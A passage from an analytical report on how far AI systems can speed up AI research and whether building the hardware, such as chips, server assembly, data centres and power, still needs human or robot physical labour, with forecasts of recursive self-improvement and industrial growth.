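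METR's assessment is independent, but readers can't check much of it because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR doesn't take payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

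The measurement has limits that more openness wouldn't remove. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. The index also consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it could overstate improvement on other tasks.

### Whether judgement sets the pace

METR's finding is the best evidence available for the view that partial coverage is enough. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, not by working alone, but the pace still seems to have roughly doubled. METR had warned in May that Anthropic paid too little attention in its February risk report to how much AI could accelerate research before automating all of it.

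Anthropic argues that AI assistance might greatly increase research output even if Claude never learns to choose research directions. Ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart. Between them, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which Claude does well. On this view, a person who spends the day choosing directions for many agents can produce far more research than one who also has to write the code.

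The opposing case starts with the work that AI can't yet do well. Anthropic admits that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals. Its staff also now have more ideas and tools than they can pursue, which suggests that people need to exercise more judgement as the work gets easier. In METR's November tests, the models designed new evaluations of AI systems, which is part of AI research, but METR's researchers found none of the evaluations useful. McCandlish says METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

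By Amdahl's law, the time spent on judgement limits how much automating the rest of the work can speed up research, but the limit could be high. If choosing questions and interpreting results took 10 per cent of the original time, automating everything else could make research up to ten times as fast. If they took 40 per cent, the limit would be 2.5 times. The two sides therefore disagree more about how much judgement research needs than about whether Claude has good judgement.

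AI agents could reduce the need to choose experiments well, because a researcher with ten ideas could have agents test them all overnight instead of picking one. This works for small experiments, but less well for a company's largest training runs, which cost too much to repeat ten times, or when a method succeeds on small models and fails on large ones, as the agents' method for supervising stronger models partly did. Faster researchers may also have to wait for computers. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* argues that speeding up labour fivefold need not make progress five times as fast, because research requires more than labour.

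Judgement may also improve. Anthropic suggests that models could eventually acquire "research taste", as they did the ability to explain jokes. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent in the test of next steps gives this some support, but that test only covers decisions within a project. Choosing the project is harder, and nobody has comparable results for it.

If models keep improving, the speed-up could compound, since a better model would help to build the next one sooner. Whether it does depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Suppose each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast. If each improvement takes 1.2 times as much research as the last, each generation arrives in 80 per cent of the time the previous one took. If each takes twice as much, each generation takes a third longer and progress slows. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but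 it was not confident about this because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's index to forecast that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. The mid-2027 forecast extends a real but short trend, while the end-of-year forecast requires work at AL5, and Anthropic has not yet recorded any.

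A much faster laboratory would not necessarily fill the gaps in its models' abilities. METR found a doubling on well-specified tasks, where a program can check the answer and an agent can keep trying until the score rises. A model that arrives in half the time may be twice as far ahead on such tasks but no better at judging a research result or handling a dish. For the successor to gain those abilities, somebody has to choose them as research goals, which is the part of the work Claude does worst, and find a way to tell whether an experiment has brought them closer.

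## Whether building AI also requires physical work

Claude runs on computers that people built and maintain. A laboratory that doubled the pace of its research would still have to wait for people to build its next data centre. How much of AI development a system can do therefore depends partly on whether building the hardware counts as AI development.

### Three abilities

People who talk about AI building AI often fail to distinguish three abilities. The first is improving AI software on existing computers, as Claude increasingly helps to do. The second is directing people and existing factories to make more hardware, for instance by ordering chips, planning a building and telling a technician which cable to replace. The third is making and maintaining the hardware without people, which would take robots that can do the work of technicians, electricians and builders.

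Brockman's claims mainly require the software ability. Earlier in 2026, according to R&D World, he described himself as "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI and expected AI to soon handle almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. Much of a factory manager's work happens on a computer, so this prediction also covers much of the work of directing people, but it doesn't require a machine that can replace a broken fan. OpenAI's charter requires hardware work only if that work accounts for enough of the economy's value. Nilsson's employment test includes hardware work because people are paid to build data centres. The educated adult in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition usually has none of the three abilities.

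If existing computers suffice, better software alone may produce a successor that fills the gaps in today's models. For AI to keep growing without human help, it would also need robots to do the physical work.

### From wafer to working server

Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 is a cabinet of chips that works as a single computer. In Nvidia's *Built in Fort Worth*, Huang says that the system has one and a half million parts, weighs two tons and costs $4 million. It passes through roughly these stages:

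| Stage | Specialised machines | People | A more general robot would have to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip fabrication | Print circuits on silicon wafers and carry the wafers between tools | Install, clean and repair the tools | Open a tool, find the worn part and replace it without leaving dust |
| Packaging | Join processors and memory on a shared base | Set up machines for new designs, investigate defects | Refit a machine for a design it has never handled |
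| Assembly | Solder parts to boards, run tests | Fit heavy parts, plug in cables | Handle flexible cables in tight spaces |
| Data-centre construction | Survey, demolish, lay bricks | Install wiring, pipes and cooling | Work on a site that changes every day |
| Power supply | Generate and regulate electricity | Build lines and substations, service turbines | Work safely on heavy equipment outdoors |
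| Repair | Detect faults, move work to other servers | Replace parts and cables | Find the right port among thousands and reach it |

The early stages need the fewest workers. Huang told Lex Fridman in March that "so much of the manufacturing is already robotics" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Jensen Huang*). Chip factories still need people largely because the machines break down, often in ways nobody planned for.

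Assembly is less automated. In October, Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn published results for robots that assemble GB300 test trays, which Nvidia uses to check its systems before delivery. The robots had to fasten a power bar with 16 screws, then plug in four cable connectors. ServerNews' *«Машины, которые делают машины»* reports that they installed the bar successfully more than 95 per cent of the time, against a target of 99.5, and took 160 seconds, against a target of 124. Their success rate with the connectors was 90 to 95 per cent. Each connector took about 40 seconds, so all four would take about 160, against a target of 72.

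If the connector success rate applies to each cable separately and failures are independent, a robot would plug in all four cables without a mistake 66 to 81 per cent of the time. Nvidia accepts that the technology isn't ready for wide use, partly because the robot arms don't yet coordinate well.

World Journal's *Nvidia攜鴻海攻AI 機器人幫大忙 伺服器產線自動化首曝光* presents the same project as a triumph. It adds that Foxconn has shipped racks of the next model, Vera Rubin, to Microsoft from a production line that is 100 per cent automated. That is hard to reconcile with robots that still struggle with four cables on the older model, unless engineers have removed the awkward cables from the new design. A list of the tasks people still do on that line would resolve the discrepancy.

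Construction depends far more on people. Infobae's *Meta estaría probando robots para reparar servidores y conectar cables* (2026) reports that Huang expects factories and data centres to need hundreds of thousands of workers, and expects demand for electricians, plumbers and carpenters to rise over the next decade. Rivière and Denain say that robots on building sites mostly do single steps such as bricklaying, and that fully automating just those steps would still be major progress for an industry whose productivity has barely grown in decades.

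Meta has begun testing robots for repairs in its data centers. One connects and disconnects network cables. Another presses a computer's power button with a mechanical pointer on a remote command from a person. At Meta's Prometheus campus, wheeled robots with jointed arms put components in place. The 80 per cent figure in the headline of TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* is one worried employee's estimate of how much of some people's workload the robots could take over, not a measured result.

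### Wiring a PC

Epoch AI's robot review includes a small test of this kind of work. The robot is given an open desktop computer with the main components already in place and must connect at least three types of cable: one for a disk drive, one for power and one for an external device. The computer must then start and work normally, which makes success hard to exaggerate. The task is representative of much other cable work because the space is cramped and the robot can't see all of it.

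By February 2026 no robot had attempted the full task, but Rivière and Denain found progress on parts of it. A Google robot plugged power, USB and network cables into the front of a computer and removed them. In another experiment, a robot inserted four types of rigid connector with 100 per cent success, taking 27 seconds each. The battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs and claims 99 per cent reliability at human speed. This result is the most impressive because the connectors hang on flexible cables that twist and sag. But all these robots worked on ports that were easy to reach.

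The GB300 robots have since come closer, handling flexible cables and working to very small tolerances. Their job was still easier in one respect because they practised on one tray design, whereas a technician has to repair whatever machine has failed. A robot that could wire unfamiliar PCs could probably do many of the repairs in Meta's trials, but it might still be unable to repair the machine that printed the chips.

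### How much dexterity matters

Rivière and Denain describe two views of what better robot hands would be worth to manufacturers. The first is that factories have already split their work into narrow steps for machines and judgement for people, so few manual bottlenecks remain. Nvidia's history gives this some support. Data centres used to receive parts and assemble the computers on site. Huang says the newer racks are too dense for that, so suppliers now build them in factories and ship them whole. This moved delicate work from many different buildings to a few controlled ones, where machines have a better chance of doing it.

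The other view is that more general robots would be able to do work that doesn't justify a custom production line. Nvidia gives this reason for its test-tray project. Its designs change quickly and it needs relatively few trays, so a line built for one design would be out of date too soon. Construction and repair are stronger examples, because each building differs and a machine can fail in many ways.

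Both views can be right, because dexterity matters little to the second ability, where the system directs people, but a great deal to the third, where it works without them. If manual work makes up 2 per cent of a chip factory's costs, better robots could save the owner at most 2 per cent. But a factory with no people in it would stop when the first machine jammed, unless a robot could fix it.

### Where hardware holds AI back now

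Laboratories already have fewer computers than they could use. Brockman said OpenAI was giving up Sora, its video generator, partly because it was difficult to sustain two separate kinds of model "in a world where there is limited compute".

In the March interview, Fridman asked Huang about the companies that could delay production: ASML, which makes the machines that print the finest circuits; TSMC, which packages the chips; and SK Hynix, which makes their high-bandwidth memory. Huang said he worked on the supply chain all the time but didn't lose sleep over it, since his suppliers had told him what they would do and he believed them. He has an interest in sounding confident, because customers plan around his deliveries.

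Huang's account of the memory chips shows how slowly supply responds to demand. About three years earlier, he had to persuade several chief executives to invest in high-bandwidth memory, which hardly anyone then used outside supercomputers. This year's supply therefore depends partly on decisions made before the demand existed. He also says that new designs for AI models appear about every six months and new hardware designs about every three years. Even if researchers worked faster, they could only use memory from factories that companies had already decided to build.

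Power is more flexible. Huang calls power a concern, though not the only one. Utilities build a grid for the few days of highest demand each year, and he estimates that it otherwise runs at about 60 per cent of its peak. He suggests contracts under which data centres would slow down or move their work elsewhere on those days, in return for the spare electricity during the rest of the year. This could provide more power without a new plant, and an AI system could help with design and scheduling. Once the spare capacity ran out, somebody would still have to build power stations.

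### People as hands

A system without robots could pay or persuade people to do its physical work. In the 2023 forum dispute, one reader suggested that, for this reason, an AGI with superhuman social skills wouldn't strictly need robots. Another objected that it would still need good spatial reasoning, because even if people followed its instructions exactly, it would have to know what effects their movements would have.

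In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describe how AI might direct physical work in industry. Workers would carry phones with cameras and microphones, and an AI system would watch, advise each of them and rearrange the work of whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that physical output could rise about tenfold. They multiply a factor of 2 from raising ordinary workers to the level of the best, 3 from running every firm as well as the top firms, and 2 from moving office workers to manual jobs, then round the result down from 12.

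This estimate is probably too high, at least in the short run. The most productive firms are ahead partly because they have better workers and machines, so multiplying the first two factors counts some of the same advantage twice. Twice as many people also can't produce twice as many chips if the machines are already running day and night. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough note and say they are uncertain about the size of each gain.

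How much physical understanding the system needs depends on the skill of the people carrying out its instructions. An experienced electrician told to "connect this rack" will notice that the cable is too short and fetch another, while a novice may need to be told where to put each finger. Skilled workers can therefore make up for much of what the system doesn't know, but their doing so doesn't show that the system understands the physical work.

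In Anthropic's robot experiments, language models tended to interfere with a trained robot model on familiar tasks, though the best models now interfere much less and can help with unfamiliar tasks. If people respond the same way, constant advice would annoy a good electrician and slow the job, but advice about an unfamiliar fault could be valuable.

Companies are already trying to sell AI that directs work in this way. Nvidia has announced a reference design for an AI factory manager that follows live data and coordinates other agents and machines. A useful trial would give the AI manager and an experienced human manager the same factory, staff and orders, and compare what each produced.

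### The odds of building Nvidia

Huang's remark about AI agents and his own company came in answer to Fridman's question about an AI-built company worth $1 billion, not in a discussion of physical work. Huang thought AI could already build such a company, and pointed out that Fridman hadn't said it must last. He imagined a simple app that a few billion people pay 50 cents to use before the business collapses. He then added that "the odds of 100,000 of those agents building NVIDIA is zero percent."

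He was contrasting a brief success with a lasting company. He gave no reason for the figure, and he didn't mention robots or factories. Elsewhere in the interview, though, he describes what building Nvidia involves. He visits suppliers, draws pictures, lets them question him and then asks each to invest several billion dollars. He says they agree because they trust him. An AI agent could produce the same pictures and arguments, but these might not persuade a supplier to invest billions.

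So the obstacle he describes is mostly a matter of judgement and trust, which are part of directing people. It is also weak evidence about general intelligence, because 100,000 people picked at random would very probably fail to build Nvidia too.

### Whether robots would soon follow

Many forecasts avoid the problem of needing human physical labour by assuming that robots will arrive shortly after AI masters office work. Second Thoughts expected highly capable robots to follow "within a few years at most". A reader asked how plausible this was, given that industries which rely on physical labour produce more than a quarter of American output. The author admitted that his answer was "handwaving" but gave three reasons: the methods behind language models were already working in robotics, AI that could do office work would speed up the development of robot software, and investors would invest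 heavily once the goal seemed close.

The evidence for the first two reasons is now better. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes its models' recent gains in robotics to general scaling, not to any special effort. This counts against Amelia Michael's view that better language models do little for robots, although a model may get better at directing a robot without making it more dexterous.

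Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ENPIRE*, went further and had coding agents do the robot research. People showed an agent a few minutes of successes and failures, then helped correct the programs it wrote to recognise success and put the objects back for another try. The agent then worked alone. It read the literature, changed the training code, ran the robot, studied the recordings and tried again. Learning to insert a pin took about 40 minutes with eight robots and eight agents, compared with more than an hour and a half with one of each.

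The coding agents taught robots to push a block into position, fill a box with pins and cut a zip tie with 99 per cent success. They also taught robots to seat graphics processors in a motherboard, a step in assembling the server. But an attempt counted as a success if the robot completed the task within eight tries, so a robot that succeeded on 44 per cent of tries would reach 99 per cent if the tries were independent. The robots also began some tasks at the hardest step, with the part already in position. All three agents solved the block task in simulation, but two of them failed on the real robot.

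The experiment shows how self-improvement could enter robotics through a coding agent. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that a robot that learns to grasp better doesn't gain the ability to edit its own training program. In ENPIRE the coding agent does the editing, so an advance in software can improve the robots without any robot understanding how. The gains still covered one task at a time, and people had to prepare each task.

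### Factories that copy themselves

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) distinguishes between intelligence, technology and industrial explosions. An intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research, could begin with software on existing computers. A technology explosion, in which AI speeds up the development of other technologies, needs laboratories and experiments. An industrial explosion, in which robots do all the work of making robots and so could grow in number without more people, also needs mines, power plants and factories.

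Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial loop to start later than the software loop and to run more slowly at first. AI research involves a narrower range of tasks, and records of office work are easier to collect than records of physical work. A company can also run millions of copies of a new model at once, whereas making millions of robots takes years.

They divide industrial growth into three stages: AI-directed human labour, fully autonomous robot factories and finally nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things on an atomic scale. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. With plentiful AI labour and today's physical technology, they tentatively estimate that self-copying factories would have a doubling time of around a year. Growth would speed up as robots got cheaper to make, and they guess that the growth rate would double after every one to five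 doublings of the stock.

If the doubling time halved after every three doublings, for example, the first three would take three years, the next three 18 months and the next three nine months. The stock would grow 512-fold in just over five years. Starting from today's six-year doubling time, the same growth would take more than 31 years even with the same halving, so the forecast depends heavily on the first estimate. Davidson and Hadshar think doubling could eventually take days or weeks, because fruit flies, which also have brains and build copies of themselves, can double in days. In a later conversation, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill argue that the case for self-improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software.

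Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates a similar starting speed with a different method. He uses American government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He calculates that, without new technology, a complete set of industries could produce a second set in about a year, doubling the economy, if people consumed none of the output. Reinvesting only half the output would lengthen the doubling time to 20 months. Starting from today's factories would be slower still, with electricity generation taking about four years to double.

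Binder supposes that a $30,000 robot runs around the clock and replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour, so it pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks. A robot five times slower than a person would need about 30 weeks, which is still an excellent investment. But a robot that can't do the job at all never pays for itself, so the whole forecast depends on Binder's claim that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot.

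Binder's best support for his claim is that people have used remote-controlled arms for skilled work since the late 1940s, which suggests the machinery is good enough if it is controlled well. He also argues that remote jobs such as animation and mechanical engineering already require spatial reasoning and physical prediction. But an animator can spend a day on two seconds of movement, whereas a robot has to react while a glass is slipping. If controlling a robot from a distance counts as a remote job, Binder's claim is true by definition, and AGI in his sense may arrive long after AI has mastered office work.

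Rodney Brooks wasn't replying to Forethought or Binder, but his forecast would delay the robot stage in this way. He predicts that the hands of working robots will still be "pathetic" beyond 2036. If he is right, AI-directed human labour could grow in the meantime, but factories without people could not. Binder answers the dexterity objection by saying that amputees farm and weld with a simple two-fingered hook that has no sense of touch. However, users of such a hook can still feel the pull of its cable, and they have a lifetime of experience with tools.

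Binder acknowledges that robots may fail at some tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 could move to the one that remained. This works if the remaining task is carrying boxes, but if it is repairing the machines that print chips, the freed workers would need long training first, and chip production would have to wait.
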